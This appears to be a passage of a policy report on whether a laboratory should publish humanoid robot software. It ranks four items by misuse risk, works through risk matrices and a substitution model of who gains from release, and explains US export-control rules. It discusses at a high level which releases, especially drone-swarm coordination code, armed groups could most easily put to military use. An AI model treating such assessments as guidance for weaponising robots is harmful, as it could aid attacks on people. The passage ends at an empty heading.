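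One of the documents, an August 2025 paper from the National University of Defence Technology, models an attack on an occupied building. Six robots, which could be humanoids, robot dogs or unmanned vehicles, split into two teams and clear the rooms alongside ground troops. The scenario relies on equipment that the paper forecasts within five to ten years. Some Ukrainians hope to move faster. In September 2026, the former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov set a challenge to achieve a confirmed battlefield result with a humanoid within six months (Parakilas, 2026, *Could humanoid robots replace soldiers on the battlefield?*).

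### Why humanoids are unlikely to spread like drones

The most obvious difference between humanoids and small drones is cost. A Phantom costs about $150,000, and even the $16,000 G1 costs far more than a small drone that its owner expects to lose. Foundation's long-term goal is a cost of less than $20,000 per robot. Ground robots on wheels or tracks are already cheaper and simpler than humanoids. Their spare parts are also easier to find, according to RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026), which predicts that ground robots will mostly play supporting roles for the foreseeable future.

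Humanoids have become fast over short distances. Walia (2026), in *Terminator now*, reports that the Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds at the Beijing robot games, an average of about 42 kilometres an hour. But a sprint at a sports event is little evidence of how well a robot can cross broken ground with a load. Range is a more serious limit than speed. RAND notes that in Ukraine the enemy can see and hit almost anything that moves within 20 kilometres of the front line. Foundation was aiming for six hours of running time with its second model. At a steady four kilometres an hour, that robot would cover about 24 kilometres, enough to cross the zone once but not to return. The 2022 racing drone flew several kilometres to its target at speed.

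The gap in numbers is even larger. Ukraine launches up to 9,000 drones a day, according to the Ukrainian outlet prm.ua. Rzeczpospolita's *„Ukraiński Terminator”. Pierwsze roboty humanoidalne przechodzą testy* (2026) reports 66,000 missions by Ukrainian ground robots in the first half of 2026, or about 365 a day. The humanoid trial involved two robots, which were also fragile. The Phantom depends on about 20 motors, and Militarnyi's *Ukraine Receives Phantom MK-1 Humanoid Robots for Testing* mentions that one fell several times during a visit by Time journalists. A high failure rate is much harder for an army to accept in a handful of expensive robots than in thousands of cheap drones.

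Humanoids may have an advantage indoors. Juo-Min Chou, a researcher at a Taiwanese defence institute, told Reuters that two hands and two feet could be useful in buildings, tunnels and ships, where a machine may have to climb and handle objects. She expects four-legged, wheeled or tracked robots to remain cheaper and easier to deploy in numbers for simpler reconnaissance or supply work. The Chinese government seems to have reached a similar judgement. The export controls on advanced robots that it announced on 30 November appeared to exempt most finished two-legged humanoids. The Associated Press' *What to know as China tightens export controls on advanced robots* (2026) attributes this exemption to their limited military potential.

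The drone analogy therefore holds for software but not yet for hardware. Betaflight was so useful to soldiers because they could already buy a cheap aircraft that could carry a munition. A humanoid's main shortcomings are its battery, price and mechanical strength, which downloaded software can't fix. Humanoids also lose their balance, and a better walking controller could prevent some of those falls.

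Weights that run on the robot also have a military advantage over a hosted model, because a robot with a capable model on board could continue its task after losing contact. Jamming or bad terrain can cut the radio link to an operator, and RAND points out that a robot relying on remote computing has the same weakness.

### How well open models perform

A model that fails at most tasks is of little use to anyone, including people who want to cause harm. Open models' scores vary widely from one test to another. *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling* reports scores on LIBERO and on RoboCasa, a set of simulated household tasks, for three open models after tuning with 50 demonstrations. The models are NVIDIA's GR00T-N1 and two from the company Physical Intelligence, π0 and π0.5.

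| Model | LIBERO, average success | RoboCasa, average success | RoboCasa, picking up and placing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T-N1 | 93.9% | 36.0% | 18.6% |
| π0 | 94.4% | 42.4% | 14.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 41.4% | 21.5% |

*Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling* (2026) compared its own model with these figures, and it scored somewhat higher, at 97.9% and 50.0%. The last column covers the basic skill of moving an object from one place to another, which all three models in the table failed roughly 80% of the time or more. Someone who saw only the first column would think these models were ready for work.

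Robot models perform worse when conditions change. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) found that the open systems it tested differed by only 1.58 points under clean conditions, but differed much more in how they coped with disturbances and changed instructions. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) notes that such models are usually more sensitive to the camera's viewpoint and to the starting positions of robot and objects than to lighting or background. Moving a model to a different robot immediately changes the viewpoint. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) found many mistakes in simulation that the usual scoring does not report, so a model with a respectable success rate can still behave clumsily or unsafely.

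The best independent evidence on real humanoids is still RoboColosseum, in which no tuned model completed any of the five G1 tasks. NVIDIA's own tests of GR00T 2 suggest that models are more capable.

Poor scores are only partly reassuring. A robot that breaks one plate in ten is too unreliable to sell for household use, but an attacker may need it to succeed only once. Some harmful uses, such as walking to a given place with a camera or a load on the robot's back, require no manipulation and depend on the robot's controller and battery. We can therefore learn a lot from the low scores about the risk from item (b), but almost nothing about the risk from item (a).

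### What makes a release easy to misuse

Righetti and Boulanin judge the likelihood of misuse by the effort someone would need to obtain, modify and misuse the work. Mature software reduces that effort because other people have already found the bugs. For example, the Linux Foundation's *Drone & Flight Controller Firmware* counts 9,901 contributors from 994 organisations for PX4, an open autopilot for drones, and values the software at $622 million. A soldier who installs software of that quality benefits from years of other people's testing, whereas the code released with a typical robotics paper may have been used by only a few people in one laboratory.

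Documentation lets people use a published robot model with less expertise. If a camera calibration is unexplained, an army can pay an engineer to work it out, but a small group may give up. Documentation also lets honest researchers reproduce a result, so a laboratory that removes it loses much of the benefit of publishing.

A model's generality may come to matter most. Righetti and Boulanin argue that open models become more "misuse-ready" as they learn to work with many bodies and sensors, because the recipient has less engineering left to do. The risk also depends on the application. They rate drone flight software as riskier than an open-source surgical robot because people can misuse it more directly and cause harm over a wide area. They also see more opportunity for malicious users in research on swarming, in which many robots act together, than in research on surgery.

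### What a release enables today

An open release in December 2026 shortens development for a state that already has humanoid robots and engineers. It provides a tested way to make a robot walk, a model to tune for simple handling tasks, or data to train on. The state would probably use these for trials, carrying supplies and scouting. An armed group gains very little from the parts of a release that work only on humanoids, and more from any part that also works on drones.

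Several developments would change this assessment. A weatherproof humanoid that ran for six hours, got up after a fall and cost less than $20,000 would remove most of the hardware obstacles, and manufacturers are working on all of these. The software development to watch for is an open model that succeeds at most tasks after outside testers transfer it to a new robot with only a few demonstrations. NVIDIA's results suggest this may be close. A confirmed battlefield result of the kind Fedorov asked for would be further evidence, although a single success with expert support would not prove that the robots work in large numbers.

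### Ranking the four items

The coordination program, item (d), is the easiest of the four to misuse. It needs no training, and armies and armed groups already own drones or wheeled vehicles that it could direct. There is also demand for such programs. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research organisation, reports that Russian forces are developing artificial intelligence for drone swarms so that they need fewer trained people. Small groups might find it harder to use than a single-drone program, since they would have to keep several machines running and in contact with each other. If the laboratory's version works only in simulation, it is less certain that this program is the easiest to misuse.

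The walking controller comes second. Walking is useful for almost any mission, and a capable engineer could use the training code to adapt the method to a larger military robot. The user would still need a way to steer the robot and keep it powered. The G1 also comes with walking software, so even if the released controller is easy to misuse, it may add little to what a G1 owner can already do.

The manipulation model ranks third because a user must tune it and match its cameras, and even then it often fails. Its rank is also the most likely to change, since each improvement in general-purpose models removes some of that work.

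The dataset is the hardest to turn into a working harmful robot, because the recipient has to train a model first. Most armed groups could not do this, but a state research programme easily could, and Chinese military institutions are seeking training data. But the dataset and the manipulation model pose the greatest risk to the people who download the files, because tampering is hardest to spot in them.

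## Estimating how much risk a release adds

A release can be easy to misuse and still add little risk, because the people who would misuse it may already have something just as good. The laboratory therefore has to estimate how much risk each of its four items would add, as well as how easily someone could misuse it. Righetti and Boulanin find little guidance in robotics on assessing dual-use risk, so they borrow a standard tool from risk management.

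### Scoring two items with a risk matrix

The tool is a risk matrix. A reviewer scores the likelihood of misuse and the severity of the harm, each from 1 to 3, then multiplies the two scores. The example matrix in Righetti and Boulanin labels the products as follows.

| | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood 1 | 1, low | 2, low | 3, medium |
| Likelihood 2 | 2, low | 4, medium | 6, high |
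| Likelihood 3 | 3, medium | 6, high | 9, high |

The reviewer judges severity by who or what the misuse affects, whether the damage happens once in one place or repeatedly over a wide area, and whether the misuse causes it directly or only through later events.

The walking controller, item (a), might score 3 for likelihood, because armies are already testing humanoids, and 1 for severity, because those robots are still few and have limited battery power. The product is 3. The coordination program, item (d), might also score 3 for likelihood, and 2 for severity, because it could direct several drones at once but does not supply the drones or any weapons. The product is 6.

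A mistake in the published example makes both scores ambiguous. The table labels a score of 3 medium, but the caption puts scores from 1 to 3 in the low band. The table labels a score of 6 high, but the caption includes it in both the medium band (4 to 6) and the high band (6 to 9). According to the caption, low risk may need no action, medium risk requires measures to reduce it, and high risk must be drastically reduced or avoided. The laboratory could therefore publish the walking controller as it stands if it follows the caption's bands, but would have to add safeguards first if it follows the table's label. A laboratory can avoid this problem by settling the bands before it scores anything.

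Even with clearer bands, the scale would be very coarse. The two items received the same likelihood score even though the coordination program is easier to misuse. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) notes that many organisations use such matrices but that little research rigorously tests whether they improve decisions. It also shows that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. Matrices perform worst when more severe hazards are less likely, as may well be the case for robot software.

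The most serious gap for a laboratory is that the matrix does not account for substitutes. A walking controller would score 3 whether it was the first published or the fiftieth.

### Comparing a release with what already exists

The risk a release adds, which much of the literature calls marginal risk, is the harm it makes possible beyond what people could already do without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives a method for assessing this risk. The paper covers large general-purpose models with downloadable weights, mainly for language and images, but the method works for any release that people might misuse.

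The assessment has six steps. The assessor first names a specific threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. The second and third steps are to describe the risk and the defences that exist without the release. The assessor then looks for evidence that the release would add to the risk, considers how easily defences could adapt, and states the uncertainties and assumptions.

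For the coordination program, the threat might be an armed group that wants one person to direct ten drones. Armed groups already fly drones one at a time, and armies can jam the radio links. The laboratory would have to find out whether its program can control more machines, or requires less skill, than programs anyone can already download. If so, the assessor asks whether jamming would still work against drones that need fewer radioed instructions. The analysis assumes that software written for walking robots would work on drones with modest changes, and that assumption needs testing.

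Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk from open models that find software flaws to be low, because attackers already had automated tools for this and defenders could use the models too. They judged the added risk from fake sexual images of real people to be considerable, because users could tune open models to depict a particular person, the images had already caused harm, and good defences were hard to find. They also applied their six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six of the studies had not completed every step. The gaps do not prove those studies wrong, but the studies alone cannot show that open models increased the risk.

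Evidence on how much risk a release adds remains limited. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still describes the added risk of open-weight models compared with closed ones as unclear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) presents added risk as one way to evaluate open releases but warns that estimating it is complex and depends on context. Neither finding is specific to robots.

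The risk a release adds also depends on the alternative. Kapoor and colleagues suggest comparing open release with more restricted forms of release and with the current situation, and they caution against assuming that closed models are safe. The laboratory could host its manipulation model on a server instead, so the added risk of publishing the weights comes from what people could do with the file but not through the server. A walking controller must react too quickly to be hosted remotely, so the realistic alternatives are a restricted download or no release.

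Even a complete risk assessment is not enough to decide whether to publish. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not compare added risk with added benefit, account for the downsides of withholding, or cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

### Which substitutes should count

If every laboratory justifies its release by pointing to everyone else's, the total risk can keep rising while each release looks harmless. For this reason, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects to judging each open-weight release against the previous one, and calls the practice a "slippery slope". For example, if each new walking controller made misuse 5% more effective than the previous one did, misuse would be about 63% more effective after ten releases.

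Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, take a stricter position. They accept that a release matters less if attackers could discover the same thing themselves or learn it from one another. But they would not accept two common excuses for publishing: that another group will soon publish the same result, and that earlier publications have already revealed most of it. They argue that a researcher should instead ask which decision the whole field should adopt.

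Their argument is persuasive about future publications, because each laboratory's forecast that others will publish helps make the forecast true. It is weaker for files that people can already download, because nobody can recall those files and withholding a duplicate doesn't reduce the risk they pose. A sensible compromise is to count only existing releases as substitutes, not expected ones, and also to compare each new item with a fixed starting point, such as the best public model of two years earlier. Comparing with a fixed starting point would show the 63% that is missed by comparing only with existing releases.

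Substitutes also matter more for some people than for others. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a "Goldilocks zone" of actors who gain most from a publication because they are skilled enough to apply it but not to discover it themselves. Who falls in this zone depends on what is published. A new scientific insight helps highly capable groups that had narrowly missed finding it. Code helps less capable groups, since experts could write their own from the paper. Weights help people who cannot afford the training. For item (a), a state robotics programme might learn something from the training method, while a small group with one G1 would benefit mainly from the finished weights.

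### A model of who finds a substitute first

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models these differences between actors mathematically, dividing them into three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can seek a capability elsewhere if a laboratory withholds its model. They might steal weights, develop their own or use a foreign release. Defenders would use the capability for protection, but many lack the money or contacts to get it elsewhere. Opportunists have few resources and start misusing a capability mainly when access becomes easy.

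In the model, each group i finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate λ_i while the laboratory withholds its own version. A group that has searched for a year is therefore no more likely to succeed next week than one that has just begun. The average wait is 1/λ_i. If a group has several independent routes to a substitute, λ_i is the sum of their rates.

With a constant rate, the probability that a group still has no substitute after time t is exp(−λ_i·t), which starts at 1 and shrinks as time passes. A public release makes the capability available to everyone at once. It makes no difference to a group that would have had a substitute by then anyway, so the expected gain is the usefulness of the capability multiplied by the probability that the group would still have lacked it:

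added capability = q_i · exp(−λ_i·t)

Here q_i is how useful the capability is to group i, and t is the time from the release decision to the date at which the laboratory makes the comparison.

Commey's main result is that if a capability is equally useful to sophisticated adversaries and defenders, and the adversaries find substitutes faster, release helps the defenders more at every future date. Withholding then delays the defenders more than the adversaries it is meant to stop. The result reverses when defenders find substitutes faster. In one example, with substitution rates of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, release helps the adversaries about 3.7 times as much as the defenders after one year.

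The result can also change if the capability is more useful to one group than to the other. Release adds more for defenders (D) than for sophisticated adversaries (S) only if q_D/q_S is greater than exp(−(λ_S − λ_D)·t). In a case Commey gives, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the capability is five times as useful to them. After a year, release adds more for adversaries (0.68) than for defenders (0.61).

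### Working the numbers

Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so their average waits are about 1.05 and 1.43 years. If the capability is equally useful to everyone (q = 1) and the laboratory looks one year ahead, release adds exp(−0.95), or 0.39, for the adversaries and exp(−0.70), or 0.50, for the defenders. Opportunists have almost no other route, so their rate is close to zero and release adds about 1.0.

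To compare harm with protection, Commey multiplies each group's gain by a factor for how much harm or protection the group produces per unit of capability. The harm side also includes a term for irreversible losses, because the laboratory cannot recall released model weights. The table applies the formula with a factor of 1 for both adversaries and defenders throughout. The other assumptions are invented to show how the result changes with them.

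| Assumptions | Harm | Defensive gain | Larger side |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year, opportunists' weight 1 | 0.39 + 1.00 = 1.39 | 0.50 | Harm |
| One year, opportunists' weight 0.05 | 0.39 + 0.05 = 0.44 | 0.50 | Defensive gain |
| The same, with an irreversible loss of 0.1 | 0.39 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.54 | 0.50 | Harm |
| Five years, opportunists' weight 0.05, no irreversible loss | 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.06 | 0.03 | Harm |

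In the first row, release helps defenders more than sophisticated adversaries, but the opportunists outweigh both. The second row could describe a humanoid release, where the opportunists' weight falls to 0.05 because most of them have no humanoid. The result then favors release by only 0.06, and a modest allowance for irreversible loss reverses it.

The laboratory can also calculate how large the opportunists' weight can be before the answer changes. Without an irreversible loss, the defensive gain is larger after one year only if that weight is below about 0.11. With an irreversible loss of 0.1, the limit falls to about 0.01. A laboratory that cannot tell whether the weight is closer to 0.05 or 0.15 therefore cannot get a firm answer from this calculation.

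The last row shows that the release date also matters. After five years, most adversaries and defenders would have found substitutes anyway, so release helps neither group much. The opportunists still gain as much as before, because the calculation assumes they never find a substitute. That assumption becomes less plausible over time, especially if humanoids get cheaper and come with better software.

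If a state already has an equivalent model, release adds nothing to its capability, so the adversary's 0.39 falls to zero. Harm is then 0.15, including the irreversible loss, against a defensive gain of 0.50. Commey points out that withholding from such an adversary can be justified only by the other misuse and losses it prevents. The laboratory must still check that the state's model does the same job, because a controller that walks on factory floors is a poor substitute for one that crosses rubble.

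The estimate also depends heavily on whether other people's future releases count as routes to a substitute. Commey includes them, while Shevlane and Dafoe would leave them out. If they accounted for 0.45 of the adversaries' rate of 0.95, leaving them out would lower the rate to 0.50 and raise the capability that release adds after one year from 0.39 to 0.61.

### Why these results do not transfer directly to robots

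Commey calls the baseline rates illustrative assumptions, and nobody has measured them for robots. Commey also tested thousands of combinations of assumptions in a fuller version of the model, which compares four release policies, including early access for selected defenders. Controlled access was the best policy in 7.7% of cases when the inputs varied over narrow ranges and in 32.3%, about four times as often, when they varied over wide ones.

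The comparison in the table also leaves out civilian benefits, such as better hospital robots, students learning from the code and companies building products on it. Commey's fuller model includes such benefits, and they affected the ranking of policies at least as much as the speed of substitution did. The first row of the table therefore shows only that harm exceeds defensive gain under one set of assumptions, which is not a reason to withhold anything.

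Releasing a model helps defenders much more in cybersecurity than in robotics. A model that finds software flaws helps the software's owner repair them, and the repair can reach millions of computers as an automatic update. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that physical weaknesses are usually harder to fix. They cite drone attacks on oil facilities, which are hard to block because a drone can approach from many directions and strike many points. A humanoid walking controller helps defenders even less, because a building's owner cannot use it to repair weak points such as doors.

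Some people could still use a humanoid release for protection, such as bomb-disposal teams, researchers who look for faults in robots and engineers who test barriers against robots. But each unit of capability would probably produce less protection than in cybersecurity. If the defenders' weight were 0.5 instead of 1, their gain after one year would be 0.25, below the adversaries' 0.39 even with no opportunists. For most robot releases, the main argument for publishing will therefore have to be the civilian and scientific benefits.

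In war, the two sides also disagree about who the defenders are. Commey notes that cheap drones at first gave Ukraine an advantage against a larger opponent, but that this advantage shrank once both sides had adopted them.

Three technical assumptions need care as well:

- **Independent searches.** The model assumes that one group's success does not affect another's. In robotics, a single large release, such as the GR00T 2 weights that NVIDIA planned for December, could give every group a substitute on the same day.
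- **All-or-nothing access.** A group either has an adequate substitute or has none. A real group might have a controller that manages stairs but not mud.
- **Immediate use.** The basic version assumes that people can use a release as soon as it appears, although Commey also tests delays. A humanoid controller takes longer to put to work.

The model is most useful to a laboratory for separating questions that people often merge. For example, the claim that "the Chinese army already has this" is about one group's substitutes. Even if it is true, it doesn't settle what a release would add for everyone else.

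### What a laboratory can measure

A laboratory can replace several guesses about a release's risk with evidence, although it cannot measure the harm that unknown people might do. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends comparing every open-weight release with existing tools and closed models, and reports that most evaluations still do not do this systematically. The framework, from the AI safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese model developer Z.AI, covers general-purpose models, but a robotics laboratory could make the same comparison with four measurements.

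| Measurement | How to make it | What it helps to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Comparable public models | List the models, code and datasets that already do the same job on a similar robot | Whether a group already has a substitute |
| Time to reproduce | Give an outside team the paper without the code or weights, and record how long it takes to match the result | The rate λ for groups with similar skills |
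| Hardware needed | Price the robot, sensors and computer that the release requires | How many opportunists could use it |
| Performance gained | Run the new item and the best public alternative on the same robot and tasks | The usefulness q of what the release adds |

The list of public models should record whether each one works outside the laboratory that developed it. Weights that nobody else can run are a weak substitute for the proposed release, even if their published scores are good.

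Reproduction can be faster than developers expect. When OpenAI held back the largest version of its text generator GPT-2 in 2019, two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version, as Shevlane and Dafoe recount. OpenAI released its own weights 264 days after announcing the model, according to Commey. If outside teams took six months on average to match the walking controller, the rate for similar teams would be about 2 a year, and publishing the code would add only 0.14 to their expected capability after one year. An average based on one trial is very rough, though, and a result from robotics students is weak evidence about an armed group with no engineers.

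The hardware estimate should cover everything a user needs. Commey mentions Kimi K3, a language model whose developer recommends at least 64 specialised processors, so many people who can download it cannot use it. A humanoid release has a similar barrier because users need a robot. But the estimate should use the price of the cheapest hardware on which the item works after modest changes, which for the coordination program may be a few small drones.

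Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues compared the models' most dangerous capabilities with those of existing open and closed models (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). A robotics laboratory could make the same kind of comparison by testing how often its new controller and the best public one climb a staircase. If the public controller succeeds in 80 of 100 attempts and the new one in 85, release adds little risk. If the public controller succeeds in only 10 and the new one in 85, release could make a task possible that was not practical before.

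The laboratory should tune both models before running this comparison, because a recipient can tune them too. Tse and colleagues advise developers to assess the most that a well-resourced user could get out of the weights, rather than how the model behaves as released. They distinguish four levels of user, from ordinary people who run a model unchanged to organisations with resources comparable to the developer's. The levels interact because a professional team can modify a model and publish a version that anyone can run. In robotics, a skilled group might adapt a controller to a cheaper robot and share the result, which would make the original estimate of hardware cost far too high.

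The laboratory must still use judgement to set the weights for harm and the irreversible loss. It can try a range of values and report where the answer changes, as with the limit of 0.11 above. Commey suggests that a written release decision should name the date used for the comparison, the groups affected, the evidence for each estimate and the events that would reopen the question. For a humanoid laboratory, these events would include a sharp fall in robot prices or a new public model that does the same job. Tse and colleagues also recommend new tests after any material change to the training data, the model's design or the form of release.

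### Added risk from the four items

For a G1 owner, the walking controller adds only the abilities that the robot's own walking software lacks. These might include crossing rough ground or recovering from a hard push, both of which the laboratory can test directly. The training code needs a separate estimate because owners of other robots may have no equivalent for their machines.

The closest substitute for the manipulation model is the open-weight model the laboratory built it from, so the release adds only the improvement from the laboratory's own data and training. If the improvement is a few percentage points on simple household tasks, the added risk is small. It would be larger if, after a few demonstrations, the tuned model could do something the original could not do at all.

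Large public collections, including Unitree's recordings from real homes, are alternatives to the dataset. With enough robots and operators, a state programme could also record several hundred hours of its own, so the release would mainly save it time. A small group that cannot train a model on the data would gain little from it. The laboratory should look for tasks in its recordings that no public dataset covers.

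The estimate for the coordination program is the most uncertain and may be the largest. Cheap drones are common, so opportunists' lack of humanoids doesn't justify giving them a weight of 0.05 here. With a weight of 0.5 and the other one-year assumptions unchanged, the harm would be 0.89 and the defensive gain 0.50. The estimate would fall sharply if equally capable coordination software were already public, so the laboratory should first search for such software and compare the best candidate with its own program on the same simulated drones.

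## What American and European law allows a laboratory to publish

Export law doesn't depend on the laboratory's own risk estimates, so it can require a licence for a release that adds little risk and none for a much riskier one. The laboratory first checks whether a control list covers the item. It then asks whether the item is already public or comes from research meant for publication, what the funder's contract says, and which foreign nationals will see the material before publication. Suppose first that the invented laboratory is in the United States.

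### Control lists

An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled item, program or piece of know-how abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use goods, software and technology. "Technology" here means information needed to develop, produce or use an item. The State Department administers the stricter International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover defence articles on the US Munitions List.

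The robot entry on Commerce's list, 2B007, has long covered only machines built for unusual conditions, such as explosive munitions plants, intense radiation or altitudes above 30,000 metres, so it does not cover an ordinary humanoid. Software that matches no entry can still fall under the EAR, but its owner seldom needs a licence unless the rules restrict the recipient, destination or intended use.

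The Munitions List matters more for software that an army commissioned or that can fly drones. Its aircraft category has included flight-control and vehicle-management systems that let drones swarm, which it describes as interacting to avoid collisions and stay together. Item (d), the coordination program, is close enough to that description to cause concern. Governments revise both lists, so the laboratory should check the current entries shortly before it publishes.

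### How publication takes an item outside the EAR

Unclassified software or technology, even if it is on Commerce's list, is no longer subject to the EAR once the public can get it without restrictions on sharing it further. Posting it on a public website is enough. This rule is in *§ 734.7 Published* of the eCFR, the government's online copy of federal regulations, as of August 2026. It also covers manuscripts, datasets and algorithms that researchers send to co-authors, reviewers or conference organisers, provided the researchers intend to make the material public if it is accepted.

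There are two exceptions. Some encryption software stays under the EAR after publication unless it meets further conditions, so a laboratory should check any encryption code in its robot's communications. Files that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make a firearm or its frame also stay under the EAR, even when anyone can download them.

How a laboratory releases an item can determine whether it counts as published. The University of Washington's *Publicly Available (EAR)* counts websites that the public can reach "with no access controls" as publicly available. A laboratory that checks each applicant's identity and forbids recipients to share the weights probably can't rely on this rule. A non-commercial licence such as Unitree's is less of a problem, because recipients may still pass the files on. Controlled access may therefore trigger export rules that a fully public release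 would avoid.

### Fundamental research before publication

A second rule, section 734.8, covers the period before publication, when researchers have to share code among themselves. BIS's *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* defines fundamental research as work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which they have accepted no proprietary or national security restrictions. Software and technology from such research are outside the EAR if the researchers intend to publish them. The definition includes engineering and allows work with a practical purpose, so a walking controller can qualify. The research does not have to take place at a university.

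BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* explains that research intended for publication qualifies even if no journal accepts it.

The rule has two limits that matter to a robotics laboratory. First, it covers research results but not controlled material used in the research. If a manufacturer gives the laboratory controlled motor designs in confidence, those designs remain subject to the EAR even though the laboratory will publish its own results. Second, the laboratory loses the exclusion for anything it decides to keep restricted or proprietary. A university that publishes a paper but withholds the weights for safety reasons therefore brings those weights under the EAR. This may have little immediate effect if the model is unlisted, but the university would have to check who receives the file.

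In a March 2026 briefing, *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities*, the law firm Mayer Brown treats the fundamental research exclusion as current law but warns that the government may narrow it for projects or partners that pose a higher security risk.

### Funding terms

A sponsor's contract can remove the exclusion, sometimes without the researchers noticing. Section 734.8 allows a sponsor to review a paper briefly to protect patent rights or to check that it does not accidentally reveal confidential information the sponsor supplied. But Berkeley Lab's *Fundamental Research Exclusion* warns that a project loses the exclusion if it gives a sponsor or the government the right to approve publication, or if it accepts limits on the citizenship of team members.

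Suppose a warehouse company pays for the manipulation model. The contract can give the company 30 days to look for patentable inventions without bringing the weights under the EAR, but if it lets the company veto their release, the weights are subject to the EAR until the veto expires or the company gives it up. The researchers can then publish, and the exclusion applies again. Axios' *Trump administration's proposed export controls could hinder tech research* (2018) reported that academic research runs into trouble with export rules when industry funds it, because companies need permission to share controlled data.

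A laboratory must also check its government contracts for specific security controls, such as a right to withhold permission to publish or a ban on non-American team members, and satisfy them before publishing. A general reminder that export laws exist does not count as a specific control.

Some funders instead encourage openness. The University of Maine's *National Science Foundation Policy Update* reports that the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American academic science, requires researchers to deposit papers when they are published, with no 12-month delay. The rule applies to awards issued from 22 January 2026.

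### NSDD-189 and classification

The fundamental research rules go back to a Cold War dispute over Soviet use of American science. A 1982 National Academy of Sciences study, chaired by Dale Corson, found that the Soviet Union had acquired a good deal of American technology, but that universities and open scientific communication had contributed little of it. In 1985 the Reagan White House issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, which states that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible".

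Under the directive, if national security requires control of federally funded fundamental research, the government must use classification. An agency has to decide whether to classify the work before awarding a grant, and must review its grants periodically. This gives researchers some protection against vague requests to keep unclassified results quiet. An agency worried about a walking controller should either classify the project, with all the secrecy and vetting that involves, or leave the results unrestricted.

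The directive protects only federally funded work at colleges, universities and laboratories, so it does not cover a company that pays for its own research. It also allows restrictions under "applicable U.S. Statutes", so export law and any new ban that Congress passes can still restrict publication. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an early article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, welcomed the directive but warned that a careful reading revealed a loophole.

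According to National Academies material on research regulation, Condoleezza Rice reaffirmed the directive as national security adviser shortly after the September 2001 attacks, and Ashton Carter did so later at the Pentagon. Mayer Brown still called it current in March 2026. But it is a presidential policy, so a president could replace it without a vote in Congress.

### Foreign colleagues and deemed exports

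Under the EAR, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Lawyers call this a deemed export. US citizens and lawful permanent residents are not foreign persons for this purpose.

Stony Brook University's *Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* explains that conversation, writing or visual inspection can count as a release if it reveals the technology. An engineer who explains source code to a visitor could therefore be making a release, but briefly seeing a robot from across a room would normally reveal too little to count.

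Suppose a doctoral student who is an Indian citizen joins the team developing the walking controller. She can read and edit the code without a licence if the work is fundamental research and the team intends to publish it. If the team accepts a publication veto, the code becomes subject to the EAR, and the laboratory has to check whether the control list requires a licence for India, which it probably does not for ordinary humanoid software. If the robot's manufacturer supplies controlled source code in confidence, she may need a licence to see it, even though she needs none for the team's own code.

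The deemed export rule excludes object code, the compiled form of a program that a computer runs. Weights are harder to classify because people cannot read them as they read source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that access to the weights themselves is probably a release of technology. The cautious course is to treat unpublished weights like source code.

### Defence articles

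The ITAR also exclude information in the public domain, including fundamental research, but the exclusion is narrower than the EAR's. The research provision covers work at accredited American institutions of higher learning where the results are ordinarily published, so a company cannot rely on it as it can on the EAR's provision. Sharing technical data about a defence article with a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export.

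A laboratory that is unsure which set of rules applies can ask the State Department for a formal decision, called a commodity jurisdiction determination. It should do this before posting anything, because releasing defence data without authorisation is a violation even if the laboratory later deletes the file.

### The 2025 rule on weights

For a few months the United States had an export control specifically for AI weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which restricted exports of advanced chips and of the weights of some powerful models. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* notes that exporters did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May.

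The control on weights applied to closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It did not cover models whose weights anyone could download. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token, or small unit of data. A robot model with three billion weights, the size of GR00T N1.7, would therefore have needed more than five quadrillion tokens to reach the threshold:

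10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 3 × 10⁹) ≈ 5.6 × 10¹⁵

No humanoid dataset comes near that size. The rule would have left the laboratory's models alone whether or not it published them.

In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. According to Harvard Law Review, BIS rescinded the rule, but Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) refers to a policy of non-enforcement. Either way, the government was not enforcing a general export control on model weights when it turned to Anthropic a year later.

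### The order against Anthropic

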